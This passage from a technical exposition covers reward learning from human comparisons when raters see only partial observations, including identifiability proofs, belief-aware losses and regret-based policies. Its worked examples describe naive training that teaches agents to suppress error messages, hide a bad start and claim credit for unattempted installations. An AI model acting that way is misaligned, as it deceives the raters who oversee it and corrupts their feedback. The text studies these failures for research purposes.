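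$$\tilde G = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$$

for some constant $c$. The choices therefore determine the return up to a constant if and only if $\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma} = \{0\}$.

To prove this, suppose that $\tilde G$ and $G$ produce the same choice probabilities. Write $\tilde h = \mathbf{B}\tilde G$ and $h = \mathbf{B}G$ for the two lists of expected returns. The sigmoid is strictly increasing, so equal probabilities mean equal differences in expected return:

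$$\tilde h(\vec o) - \tilde h(\vec o\,') = h(\vec o) - h(\vec o\,')$$

Now fix one observation sequence $\vec o\,'$ as a reference and rearrange:

$$\tilde h(\vec o) - h(\vec o) = \tilde h(\vec o\,') - h(\vec o\,') = c$$

The middle expression does not involve $\vec o$, so the two lists of expected returns differ by the same constant $c$ everywhere. Each row of $\mathbf{B}$ sums to one, so averaging a constant gives back the same constant, and $\mathbf{B}c = c$. We can therefore move the constant inside:

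$$\mathbf{B}(\tilde G - G - c) = 0$$

This puts $G' = \tilde G - G - c$ in the kernel of $\mathbf{B}$. $G'$ is also in the image of $\mathbf{\Gamma}$, because $\tilde G$, $G$ and the constant return $c$ all come from state rewards. A reward of $c/(1 + \gamma + \ldots + \gamma^T)$ in every state gives the return $c$.

Conversely, adding any $G'$ from the ambiguity and any constant $c$ to $G$ leaves the rater's choices unchanged. The expected returns become $\mathbf{B}G + c$, because $\mathbf{B}G' = 0$, and the constant cancels whenever the rater compares two of them.

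If the ambiguity is $\{0\}$, the only compatible returns are $G + c$. If it contains a non-zero $G'$, then $G + G'$ is also compatible. This return differs from $G$ by more than a constant, because $\mathbf{B}$ leaves constants unchanged and so its kernel contains no non-zero constant.

### Checking the condition and its effect on the best policy

The ambiguity doesn't depend on what the rater actually values, as *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* points out. A developer who knew $\mathbf{B}$ and $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ could therefore find out whether comparisons would be enough before collecting any. The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent dimensions that its outputs fill, and the ambiguity has dimension

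$$\operatorname{rank}(\mathbf{\Gamma}) - \operatorname{rank}(\mathbf{B}\mathbf{\Gamma})$$

For the original coding assistant, this is 3 − 2 = 1.

*Modeling Human Beliefs* also gives an equivalent test. Each trajectory has a list of state visits, and each observation sequence has a list of the visits the rater expects to have produced it. Recovery works exactly when every trajectory's list is a weighted sum of the rater's expected lists, where the weights may be negative. The same weights then turn observation returns into true returns. For example, if a trajectory's visits equal twice those expected after $\vec o_1$ minus those expected after $\vec o_2$, its return is $2(\mathbf{B}G)(\vec o_1) - (\mathbf{B}G)(\vec o_2)$.

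When the ambiguity is larger than $\{0\}$, we still need to know whether it affects the best policy. If a change $G'$ is in the ambiguity, so is every multiple of it, so $G + tG'$ is compatible for every number $t$. If two policies differ in their average $G'$, a large positive $t$ favours the one with the higher average and a large negative $t$ favours the other, so no policy can be best for every compatible return. A policy is therefore guaranteed to be best only if, for every $G'$ in the ambiguity, all policies have the same average $G'$. This condition would hold if, for example, the hidden difference depended entirely on luck that the system couldn't influence. It fails for the coding assistant, where the change (3, −1, 0) averages 1.5 under rewriting and −1 under patching.

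This argument assumes no limit on how much the rater might care about anything. A developer who could rule out extreme returns would also rule out large values of $t$, and might then identify the best policy despite the ambiguity.

### What each assumption contributes

The theorem rests on six assumptions about the data and the rater:

| Assumption | Role in the proof |
|---|---|
| Unlimited comparisons of every pair of observation sequences | Supplies the exact choice probabilities |
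| Known choice rule | Turns probabilities into differences in expected return |
| Known sensitivity $\beta$ | Sets the scale of those differences |
| Choices by expected return | Makes the rater's valuation a matrix product, so that a kernel describes what the choices can't reveal |
| Known beliefs | Specifies the matrix |
| Time-separable return | Reduces the ambiguity from $\ker \mathbf{B}$ to its overlap with $\operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$ |

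As with full observation, the learner needs only enough comparisons to link all the observation sequences, including those that the current system rarely produces, and not a comparison of every pair. Real datasets fall far short of this. *ResponseRank* notes that the items in RLHF are typically unique pairs of a prompt and a response, so the learner fits a function of their features instead of estimating a separate value for each item. Its estimate for one answer then depends on comparisons of similar answers.

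The proof works for any strictly increasing choice rule, not just the sigmoid, but the learner has to know the rule. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case in which fitting the Boltzmann rule to a rater who doesn't follow it gets the direction of a preference wrong. The case has four answers in two groups, {a, b} and {c, d}. The rater picks a over b 49.1 per cent of the time and b over d 98 per cent of the time. Under the Boltzmann rule, the rater would pick a over d about 98 per cent of the time, but this rater does so only 12.6 per cent of the time. The log-odds in comparisons between the groups favour {a, b} on average, but the best-fitting Boltzmann rewards have a lower average for {a, b} than for {c, d}.

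An unknown $\beta$ is a much smaller problem, since it leaves only the scale of the returns undetermined. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) models choices with a set of reward weights and a temperature that corresponds to $1/\beta$, and fixes the scale by requiring the weights to sum to one.

Noise that varied between observations would be a more serious problem. It might vary because raters choose more erratically when a log contains little information. Comparisons alone can't separate the average reward of an answer from its spread, but *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that two absolute judgements can. For each answer, the learner needs the probabilities that its value exceeds a lower and a higher threshold. Under the paper's Gaussian model, these probabilities give two equations for the two unknowns, the average and the spread.

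Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people are unlikely to compute expected returns, even implicitly. Some departures from this assumption would be easy to handle. A rater who judged every log by its most likely explanation would have a belief matrix with a single 1 in each row and 0s elsewhere. But a rater who judged every log by its worst possible explanation would be taking a minimum instead of an average. No matrix can describe that, and which changes went unnoticed would depend on the rater's actual values.

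A learner could calculate the beliefs of a rater who follows Bayes' rule. After each observation, the rater updates the probability of every combination of a policy and a partial trajectory. To do this, the rater multiplies the old probability by the chance that the policy leads to the next state and by the chance that this state produces the new observation, then rescales the results to sum to one. The environment determines all of these numbers except the probability the rater gave each policy before seeing anything.

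### Stronger conditions that also suffice

Two simpler conditions also guarantee recovery, and Corollary C.4 of Lang and colleagues sets out how they relate to the exact one:

| Condition | Meaning | Sufficient to recover the return? | Necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ker \mathbf{B} = \{0\}$ | The choices would reveal any change in the returns | Yes | No |
| $\ker (\mathbf{B}\mathbf{\Gamma}) = \{0\}$ | The choices would reveal any change in the state rewards | Yes | No |
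| $\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma} = \{0\}$ | The choices would reveal any change in the returns that state rewards could produce | Yes | Yes |

The first condition implies the third. The second does too, because if $G' = \mathbf{\Gamma}R'$ lies in the ambiguity, then $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{\Gamma}R' = 0$, so $R' = 0$ and therefore $G' = 0$. The second condition is equivalent to recovering the reward function itself up to a constant, which is more than a learner needs to find the best policy.

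Neither of the stronger conditions implies the other. If an environment has a single trajectory, from state a to state b, and the rater sees everything, then the belief matrix $\mathbf{B}$ is injective. But raising the reward of a by 1 and lowering that of b by $1/\gamma$ leaves the return unchanged, so the choices can't determine the state rewards. This change is potential shaping, which is harmless. Conversely, the choices sometimes determine every state reward even though $\mathbf{B}$ is not injective, for instance when different delays reveal the hidden events.

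### Views that merge trajectories

If observations are deterministic and two or more trajectories produce the same observation sequence, the belief matrix is never injective (Proposition C.11). Suppose there are $n$ trajectories and $m$ observation sequences. Every observation sequence comes from at least one trajectory and some come from several, so $m < n$. The matrix maps $n$-dimensional vectors to $m$-dimensional ones, so its kernel has at least $n - m$ dimensions. This is true whatever the entries of the matrix are, even if the rater's beliefs are perfectly calibrated.

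For a Bayesian rater, the kernel has a separate part for each observation sequence. If $k$ trajectories produce the same sequence, the learner gets only one number, their average return weighted by the rater's probabilities, so $k - 1$ dimensions remain undetermined. For example, if a log is consistent with 1,000 trajectories, 999 dimensions remain undetermined.

So with a deterministic view that merges trajectories, recovery depends entirely on the assumed form of the reward. That assumption can greatly lower the minimum number of observation sequences. With ten states and episodes of five states each, there may be as many as 100,000 trajectories, but their returns depend on only ten rewards. The number of observation sequences must be at least the rank of $\mathbf{\Gamma}$, which is at most ten here, instead of the number of trajectories. Having that many is necessary but not sufficient,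 since the observations may still fail to separate the rewards that matter.

The four-trajectory version of the coding assistant shows how the assumption helps. Suppose the rater can't tell a slow rewrite from a slow patch but sees everything else. Comparisons of the two working programs reveal how much the rater prefers a rewrite to a patch. If returns are time-separable, the rater must prefer it by the same amount when the program is slow. The learner also knows the average return of the two slow cases from the rater's choices, so it can use the average and the difference to calculate both returns.

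However, the rater never compares the two slow cases directly. If the rater cares about rewriting only when it works, the learner will still find state rewards that fit all the feedback, but it will get the slow cases wrong.

The assumption does not help if every return function is time-separable. The image of $\mathbf{\Gamma}$ is then the whole space of return functions, the ambiguity is all of $\ker \mathbf{B}$, and recovery always fails under a deterministic view that merges trajectories. Lang and colleagues show that every return function is time-separable if the trajectories can be ordered so that each contains a state that appears in none of the earlier ones (Proposition C.27). One can then produce any return function by going through the trajectories in order and adjusting the reward of the new state in each. The original coding assistant meets this condition because "working", "slow"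 and "crashed" each appear in only one trajectory.

The same is true of every one-step choice, where picking an option leads to a single state and the return is that state's reward. Developers usually train language models on scores for whole answers, which makes each answer a single step. If two answers look identical to the rater, summing rewards over time does not help separate them. Separating them requires another restriction on the reward, such as an assumption that answers with similar features have similar values.

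The result also depends on how finely the model describes the states. Splitting "slow" into "slow after a rewrite" and "slow after a patch", and doing the same for "working", would let the model describe the rater who values rewrites only when they work. If the state includes the whole history, every return is time-separable, so the model can describe any rater. But this also removes the restriction that let the learner separate the slow cases, so the learner can't use such a flexible model to recover what a merging view hides.

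### Noisy views

Random observations can be less of a problem than deterministic ones that make different trajectories look the same. Let $\mathbf{O}$ be the matrix of probabilities $P(\vec o \mid \vec s)$, with a row for each trajectory $\vec s$ and a column for each observation sequence $\vec o$. Lang and colleagues say a view has *noise* if the possible observation sequences are the same as the possible trajectories and $\mathbf{O}$ is injective. The rater then sees what looks like a complete trajectory but may not be the true one.

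Proposition C.13 concerns a Bayesian rater who initially gives every trajectory some positive probability $p(\vec s)$. If there are as many observation sequences as trajectories, this rater's belief matrix is injective if and only if $\mathbf{O}$ is. This follows from Bayes' rule:

$$B(\vec s \mid \vec o) = \frac{P(\vec o \mid \vec s)\,p(\vec s)}{P(\vec o)}$$

The belief matrix is therefore the transpose of $\mathbf{O}$, with each column multiplied by a positive number $p(\vec s)$ and each row divided by a positive number $P(\vec o)$. Since $\mathbf{O}$ is square, none of these operations can create or remove a non-zero kernel. The exact prior therefore does not affect whether recovery is possible, as long as the learner knows it.

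The return can still be identified when the rater is wrong about what happened in a particular case. The rater averages the trajectories' returns with different weights for each observation, and a learner that knows the weights can solve for the returns. But when several trajectories always produce the same observation, the learner gets only one average of their returns.

It might seem enough for every trajectory to produce observations with its own distinctive pattern of probabilities. Lang and colleagues give a counterexample with three possible outcomes of a one-step choice (Remark C.15):

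| True outcome | Observation 1 | Observation 2 | Observation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Y | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Z | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

The three rows differ, so someone who could observe the same outcome many times would eventually work out which outcome it was. But the row for Z is the average of the rows for X and Y, so the matrix isn't injective. If the rater initially considers the outcomes equally likely, then raising the returns of X and Y by 1 and lowering the return of Z by 2 leaves the expected return given each observation unchanged. After observation 1, for example, the rater's probabilities for X, Y and Z are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 3, so the change in expected return is proportional to 4 × 1 + 2 × 1 − 3 × 2 = 0.

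True returns of 0, 0 and 3 would therefore produce the same choices as returns of 2, 2 and −1, even though Z is the best outcome under the first set and the worst under the second. Recovery in a one-step choice requires that no row be a weighted sum of the others, which is stricter than requiring the rows to differ. More comparisons don't help, because the rater judges each observation separately and never pools repeated observations of the same outcome.

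### When the learner doesn't know what the rater saw

So far, the learner has had a record of each observation. If software generates the rater's view, it can save a copy for the learner. But if the rater watches a robot in a room, the learner may know only what the robot did and how likely the rater was to notice various things. It then has choice probabilities for pairs of trajectories, averaged over what the rater might have seen:

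$$P(\vec s \succ \vec s\,') = \sum_{\vec o,\,\vec o\,'} P(\vec o \mid \vec s)\,P(\vec o\,' \mid \vec s\,')\,P(\vec o \succ \vec o\,')$$

The learner has to undo the averaging before it can invert the sigmoid, because an average of sigmoids isn't the sigmoid of an average. Theorem C.9 shows that it can undo the averaging whenever $\mathbf{O}$ is injective. With the second trajectory held fixed, the formula is an average over observations of the first, which an injective $\mathbf{O}$ allows the learner to undo. Repeating this step for the second trajectory gives the choice probabilities for pairs of observations. If $\mathbf{B}$ also meets any of the three conditions in Corollary C.4, the learner can recover the return up to a constant.

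This requirement on $\mathbf{O}$ is sufficient but not necessary. Lang and colleagues give the example of an environment with one trajectory and two possible observations of it. $\mathbf{O}$ then has one row and two columns, so it can't be injective. But both observations have the same expected return, so the rater chooses between them at random whatever that return is, and the learner has nothing to infer.

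If observations are deterministic, $\mathbf{O}$ is always injective, because a learner that knows the trajectory and how the view works can deduce what the rater saw. The learner therefore loses nothing by having no record of the rater's observations, but $\mathbf{B}$ is still not injective if different trajectories produce the same observations. In general, $\mathbf{O}$ can be injective only if there are at most as many observation sequences as trajectories, and $\mathbf{B}$ only if there are at least as many. Both can be injective only when the numbers are equal, as they are in a noisy view. With such a view, a Bayesian rater whose prior gives every trajectory some probability satisfies both conditions, so the learner can recover the return without knowing what the rater saw on any occasion.

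### A loss function that uses the rater's beliefs

The theorem also leads to a training method. Standard RLHF fits a reward model $R_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, by making the rater's recorded choices as probable as possible. Lang and colleagues keep this procedure but calculate the predicted probabilities from the rater's expected returns:

$$P_\theta(\vec o \succ \vec o\,') = \sigma\big(\beta\,((\mathbf{B}\mathbf{\Gamma}R_\theta)(\vec o) - (\mathbf{B}\mathbf{\Gamma}R_\theta)(\vec o\,'))\big)$$

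For $N$ comparisons, let $\mu_k$ be 1 if the rater chose the first option in comparison $k$ and 0 otherwise. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Big[\mu_k \log P_\theta(\vec o_k \succ \vec o_k') + (1-\mu_k)\log P_\theta(\vec o_k' \succ \vec o_k)\Big]$$

With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the rater's for every pair. By Theorem 5.2, this happens exactly when the learned return is $G + G' + c$ for some $G'$ in the ambiguity (Proposition C.5). The result requires a reward model that can represent any table of state rewards and data that include every possible observation sequence.

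Fitting a reward directly to whole observation sequences, without the belief matrix, would recover only the observation return, which is what misleads the naive learner. Fitting a reward to each observation separately creates a further problem, which Zolnouri and Cayci describe for learners with noisy observations. Two histories can end in the same observation but justify different beliefs, and therefore different expected rewards. A model that ignores the history has to give that observation the same reward in both cases. The belief matrix avoids this because it has a separate row for each complete observation sequence.

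The drawback is the size of the matrix. In the example with ten states and episodes of five states, it could have 100,000 columns, and that number grows tenfold with each additional step. Lang and colleagues therefore present the method as a proof of concept and suggest that practical versions describe beliefs about a smaller number of relevant features.

The loss is also equally low for every feedback-compatible return function. If the ambiguity is larger than $\{0\}$, which of these functions the learner ends up with depends only on the initial values of $\theta$ and the details of the optimisation.

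## Worked cases: when hidden outcomes can and cannot be recovered

The size of the ambiguity depends on the environment and on which parts of it the rater sees. Small examples show which features let a belief-aware learner recover the rater's returns, and what can go wrong when the learner can't.

### A view that is sometimes wrong

Lang and colleagues work through a one-step choice between two outcomes, a and b, worth −1 and 2 to the rater (Example C.30). The rater initially considers a and b equally likely, then sees either "looks like a" or "looks like b", which is right two times out of three. After "looks like a", the rater believes outcome a has probability 2/3, so the observation return is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0. After "looks like b", it is 1/3 × (−1) + 2/3 × 2 = 1. With β = 1, the rater prefers "looks like b" to "looks like a" with probability 0.731.

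Suppose the learner knows which outcomes it compared but not what the rater saw. When it compares b with a, both impressions are right 4/9 of the time and both are wrong 1/9 of the time. In the remaining 4/9 the two look the same, and the rater picks at random. The learner therefore finds that the rater prefers b with probability

$$\tfrac{4}{9} \times 0.731 + \tfrac{1}{9} \times 0.269 + \tfrac{4}{9} \times 0.5 = 0.577$$

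It can work back to the rewards in three steps:

1. Undo the averaging over impressions. If $q$ is the probability that the rater prefers "looks like b" to "looks like a", the sum above simplifies to $(q + 1)/3$. So $q = 3 \times 0.577 - 1 = 0.731$.
2. Invert the sigmoid. The log-odds of 0.731 are 1, which is the difference between the two observation returns.
3. Undo the rater's beliefs. The observation returns differ by only a third as much as the rewards, because 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. The rewards therefore differ by 3.

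That is the correct difference, and comparisons never determine the constant. A naive learner would use the log-odds of 0.577 directly and infer a difference of 0.31, about a tenth of the true one. It would still choose b, but it would abandon b far too easily if b turned out to have an added drawback.

The inversion also magnifies sampling error. If the learner measured 0.587 instead of 0.577, it would infer a difference of 3.5. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point takes about 2,400 comparisons of the same pair. If the rater's impressions were right only 51 per cent of the time, steps 1 and 3 would each multiply by 50 instead of 3. The rewards would still be identifiable in theory, but estimating them accurately would take more comparisons than any realistic dataset contains.

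### Hidden states that last for different lengths of time

In the next case (Example C.32), two hidden states always look the same to the rater, so the belief matrix cannot be injective. Lang and colleagues show that the rater's choices can still reveal the reward of each state if the states tend to last for different lengths of time.

In this example, the rater watches a status light that shows s when the system is idle and o when it is busy. A busy system is either running tests or retrying a failed connection. The rater values each time step of idling at 0, testing at 4 and retrying at −1, with no discounting. A busy spell is equally likely to start with either activity. At each step, testing continues with probability 0.9 and retrying with probability 0.1. The rater knows these probabilities and uses Bayes' rule.

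If the rater sees *soss*, the busy spell lasted one step. Tests end that quickly with probability 0.1 and retries with probability 0.9, so the rater thinks it was probably a retry. The observation return is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.5. If the rater sees *soos*, the spell lasted two steps. This has probability 0.9 × 0.1 for tests and 0.1 × 0.9 for retries, so the rater considers the two equally likely. The observation return is ½ × 8 + ½ × (−2) = 3.

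The learner can find both numbers by comparing these sequences with *ssss*, whose return it sets to 0. If $x$ is the reward for a step of testing and $y$ the reward for a step of retrying, then

$$0.1x + 0.9y = -0.5, \qquad x + y = 3$$

The only solution is $x = 4$ and $y = -1$.

Recovering the values here depends on time-separability, the assumption that a step of testing is worth the same in a short spell as in a long one. Four hidden trajectories lie behind the two observation sequences, but this assumption leaves the learner with only two unknowns. Without it, a one-step test could be worth 13 and a one-step retry −2, since 0.1 × 13 + 0.9 × (−2) is also −0.5. Recovery also depends on the difference in duration between the two activities. If both continued with probability 0.5, the rater would consider testing and retrying equally likely after either sequence, and both equations would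 give only $x + y$.

Now suppose the assumption is false and the rater cares only whether tests ran, not for how long. A test is then worth 4 and a retry −1, regardless of duration. The learner would fit the same two sequences with rewards of 2.31 and −0.81. Those rewards predict an observation return of 6.8 for *sooo*, but the rater's choices would imply 3.9, so in this case the mistake would show up in the data.

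### Hiding a bad start

Hidden states can also be distinguished because they appear in different combinations. Lang and colleagues describe an environment with states a, b and c, where a and b look alike (Example D.6). An episode can start in any of the three. The system always moves from b to c and stays there. It can move from a to c directly or through b.

Let a be worth −10, b 1 and c 0, with a discount factor of 0.9. A system that starts in a should pass through b, because its return is then −10 + 0.9 × 1 = −9.1, compared with −10 if it goes straight to c. But if it passes through b, the rater sees two unclear observations in a row and can tell that the episode started in a. If it goes straight to c, the rater sees only one unclear observation, which could also mean a start in b. Suppose the rater then considers the two starts equally likely. The observation return is ½ × (−10) + ½ ×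 1 = −4.5, which is higher than −9.1, so naive training teaches the system to skip b and hide the bad start. With different rewards, naive training would make the system pass through a bad b to show that it had started in a good a.

A belief-aware learner gets two equations, $x + 0.9y = -9.1$ and $0.5x + 0.5y = -4.5$, and recovers $x = -10$ and $y = 1$. Recovery fails only if the equations are multiples of each other, which happens when the rater assigns probability 9/19, or about 0.474, to starting in b. At 0.5, the equations are so close to being multiples that small errors matter a great deal. If the learner measured −4.4 instead of −4.5, it would infer that b was worth 3 instead of 1. Even when the exact condition for recovery is met, it matters in practice how close a case is to failing.

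### A quiet installation of NumPy

In another software example from Lang and colleagues, an agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. The default command logs only errors, so a successful installation leaves no message. A verbose option also reports success, but the rater dislikes the long output. Let $p_D$ be the rater's *trust*, the probability they give to a quiet success when the log shows only Python. If we count Python as worth 1 and the annoyance of verbose output as 1, the returns are:

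| What happened | What the log shows | True return |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| NumPy failed because Python was missing | An error | −1 |
| Python, then NumPy failed | Python, then an error | 0 |
| Python, then the agent stopped | Python only | 1 |
| Python, then NumPy installed quietly | Python only | 6 |
| Python, then NumPy installed verbosely | Python, then a long message | 5 |

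If NumPy installs successfully half the time, the best policy is to install it quietly, which is worth ½ × 6 + ½ × 0 = 3. A naive learner never chooses this policy, because a quiet attempt sometimes produces an error, while stopping after Python always produces the log that might mean success. If the rater's trust is above 0.3, the naive learner trains the agent to stop after Python and get credit for a NumPy installation it never attempted. If trust is below 0.3, the agent installs NumPy verbosely to prove that it did the work. Simulations by Lang and colleagues agreed with the predicted threshold except in four parameter settings, where the agent chose the verbose option although the formula predicted stopping.

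For a belief-aware learner, the ambiguity is zero. Only the log that shows just Python has two explanations, and the learner can work out the value of stopping from other logs. The first two rows show that a failed attempt lowers the return by 1. Python followed by a failed attempt is worth 0, so stopping after Python must be worth 0 + 1 = 1. With a trust of 0.9, the observation return of the Python-only log is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.5. The learner can then calculate the value of a quiet success as (5.5 − 0.1 × 1)/0.9 = 6.

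This again relies on time-separability, because the learner assumes that the rater minds a failure equally with or without Python. If the rater minded failures more once Python was in place, the learner would misjudge stopping, and the error would carry over to the quiet installation. The rater must also give a quiet success a nonzero probability. At a trust of 0.1, the learner divides by 0.1, so an error of 0.1 in the observation return becomes an error of 1 in the value of a quiet success.

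### CUDA with and without error messages

The same reasoning fails in the CUDA example, where the agent can suppress error messages. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, and it is worth 10 in both cases, or 11 with the drivers. If the rater sees a success and gives each command a probability of 0.5, the feedback reveals only the average of the two returns.

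If the reward for an open success falls from 10 to 0 and the reward for a success with errors suppressed rises from 10 to 20, the average return is still ½ × 1 + ½ × 21 = 11, so every choice probability stays the same. But the best policy changes. With an even chance of success and *r* = 1, hiding errors is now worth ½ × 21 + ½ × (−5) = 8, and logging openly is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × (−4) = −1.5. A learner with a perfect model of the rater could therefore still train the agent to hide errors. Time-separability doesn't help, because the two kinds of success are different states and each appears in only one trajectory.

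Lang and colleagues describe this ambiguity, but their set-up contains another. In the NumPy example, the learner could work out the value of stopping because an empty log had only one explanation. Here, an empty log could also mean that the agent tried to install CUDA without drivers and hid the failure. They assume that the rater is equally suspicious of an empty log and a log that shows only the drivers, so comparing the two logs reveals the value of the drivers, which the learner already knew from the logged failures. The comparison doesn't reveal how much the rater dislikes hidden failures.

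With a suspicion of 0.5, for example, the true returns after the drivers are 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. A rater with those two values reversed would give the same feedback if the values for the empty log changed by the same amounts. If the rater were more suspicious of one log than the other, the learner could distinguish stopping from hidden failures, but the ambiguity about the two kinds of success would remain.

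### A simulated comparison of naive and belief-aware learning

Lang and colleagues tested both learners on the two software examples with a simulated rater. They gave each learner the rater's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of distinct trajectories. Each learner started with a list of state rewards and adjusted it by logistic regression over 113,400 updates. The belief-aware learner used the correct belief matrix. They then used value iteration to compute the best policy for the learned rewards. They repeated each training run ten times.

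The table shows what the agent did after installing the drivers or Python. The numbers in brackets are the true value lost compared with the best policy, calculated from the rewards in the examples.

| Setting | Naive learner | Belief-aware learner | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, success 0.5, suspicion 0.5 | Hides errors (0.5) | Hides errors (0.5) | Logs openly |
| CUDA, success 0.1, suspicion 0.9 | Logs openly (3.5) | Stops (0) | Stops |
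| NumPy, success 0.5, trust 0.9 | Stops (2) | Installs quietly (0) | Installs quietly |
| NumPy, success 0.5, trust 0.1 | Installs verbosely (0.5) | Installs quietly (0) | Installs quietly |

The naive learner failed in all four settings, while the belief-aware learner found the best policy in three. The theorem predicts the belief-aware learner's success in the two NumPy settings, where the ambiguity is zero. In both CUDA settings, returns with different best policies fit the feedback equally well, and the paper attributes the learner's success in the second CUDA setting to luck.

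All ten runs produced the same policy in every setting, so the luck was in where the training procedure tends to end up, not in a single run. A developer therefore could not have found the problem by repeating the training and looking for disagreement. In the first CUDA setting, all ten belief-aware learners learned policies that hide errors.

Because the choice probabilities and the belief matrix were exact, the experiment shows only what the method can do when its assumptions hold.

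### Picking one compatible return

A belief-aware learner can do worse than a naive one. Lang and colleagues give an example with three options, where a and b look the same to the rater and c looks different (Example C.29). Suppose a and b are each worth 1, c is worth 2, and the rater thinks a and b equally likely when seeing either one. The naive learner infers 1, 1 and 2 and correctly chooses c. For the belief-aware learner, returns of $1 + t$, $1 - t$ and 2 fit the feedback for every number $t$. If its training settles on $t = 3$, it values a at 4 and chooses a.

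The naive learner is right here because it treats options that look alike as equally valuable, and in this example they are. Its estimate is also one of the compatible returns, as it is whenever observations are deterministic, the rater rules out trajectories that contradict what they saw, and some table of state rewards can produce the estimate. Modelling the rater's beliefs shows which returns are possible, but the learner still needs a rule for acting on them.

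*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) says that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward compatible with the feedback and treat it as the true one, without estimating how wrong the result could be. It proposes choosing whatever has the smallest possible worst-case loss instead, and calls this loss the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the task.

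One simulated example estimated how strongly a person prefers one way of driving to another. After six pieces of feedback, any answer from −0.62 to 1.02 was still possible. The midpoint, 0.2, could be wrong by at most 0.82, while an answer based on an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could be wrong by as much as 1.64. The true answer was 0.39.

### Planning for the worst case

Lazzati and Metelli assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Without some such limit, the possible losses would be unbounded.

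For the coding assistant, common sense supplies a limit. The rater sees only whether the program runs, and the feedback shows that a quarter of the return of A (rewritten, working) plus three quarters of the return of B (patched, slow) equals 1.5. If we assume that the rater never prefers a crash, worth 0, to a running program, the possible returns of A and B range from 0 and 2 to 6 and 0. The true returns are 3 and 1. A policy's *regret* is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for a given return function. Four policies then compare as follows:

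| Policy | Value if A = 0, B = 2 | Value if A = 3, B = 1 | Value if A = 6, B = 0 | Lowest value | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rewrite | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Always patch | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Rewrite 40% of the time | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Rewrite 60% of the time | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The policy with the highest worst-case value rewrites 40 per cent of the time and is worth 1.2 whatever the rater's true returns are. Such mixed policies are common when rewards are uncertain. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an example in which the policy with the highest worst-case value chooses between two actions with equal probability.

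The 40 per cent figure is also how often this rater expects the assistant to rewrite. Lang and colleagues prove that a policy's apparent value equals its true value if the rater knows the policy and uses Bayes' rule. The feedback therefore determines the value of the mixture the rater expects, but of no other mixture in this case. The cautious rule selects that mixture, so the assistant does what the rater already thought it was doing.

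Rewriting could be better by up to 3 and patching by up to 2, so the assistant minimises its highest regret by rewriting 60 per cent of the time. The highest regret of that policy is 1.2, which is the uninformativeness of the feedback for this task. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) gives a similar rule for choosing between two treatments when the data don't show which is better. That rule also randomises only if either option could be the better one. If the decision has to be deterministic, it picks the option with the larger possible advantage, so here the assistant would always rewrite.

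Minimising regret also avoids a problem with maximising the lowest possible value, which is that the choice can depend on an arbitrary constant. The earlier options a, b and c are worth $1 + t$, $1 - t$ and 2. If $t$ can be anywhere between −3 and 3, a and b could each be worth as little as −2, so c has the highest guaranteed value. But comparisons don't determine the additive constant, so the learner could instead set the return of a to 0 by subtracting $1 + t$ from every return. Then c is worth $1 - t$, which could be −2, and a has the highest guaranteed value. The choice changes even though the compatible preferences are the same. The 40 per cent policy likewise depends on setting the value of a crash to 0. Regret is a difference between two values under the same return function, so the constant cancels.

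Low regret doesn't mean the learner has discovered what the rater wants. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a bound on regret for one set of available policies generally doesn't hold for another. If rewrites began to succeed every time, the same possible returns would call for rewriting 75 per cent of the time instead of 60.

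### Averaging and penalties for uncertainty

Another approach is to assign probabilities to the compatible returns and maximise the average value. This is easy to compute because a policy's value is linear in the return, so the learner can average the returns first and then find the best policy for that average. But all compatible returns predict the feedback equally well, so the feedback can't change their relative probabilities from what the developer assumed at the start.

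For the coding assistant, averaging favours rewriting if the average return of A exceeds 2.4. Weighting every possibility in the range above equally gives averages of 3 and 1, which happen to be the true returns in this example. But a developer with no reason to think a working program is better than a slow one might expect both to be worth 1.5. The average then equals the observation return, and the belief-aware learner patches, as the naive one does.

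Many methods for language models combine averaging with caution. They train several reward models and score each answer by the average, by the lowest score, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are related to one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\tau \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big]$$

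The expectation is over the possible rewards $r$ of an answer, and the positive number $\tau$ sets how cautious the score is. When $\tau$ is very large, the score is close to the average reward, and as $\tau$ approaches 0, it approaches the lowest possible reward. If the uncertainty is Gaussian, the score is the average reward minus $\frac{\text{variance}}{2\tau}$.

Hahami and colleagues stress that the score is only as informative as the assumed distribution of rewards. Hidden outcomes create a further problem because the formula scores each answer separately. The lowest possible return is 0 for both A and B, so with extreme caution the formula values every policy at 0. But the feedback shows that the weighted average of A and B is 1.5, so they can't both be worth 0. The formula loses this information, which guaranteed the mixed policy a value of 1.2.

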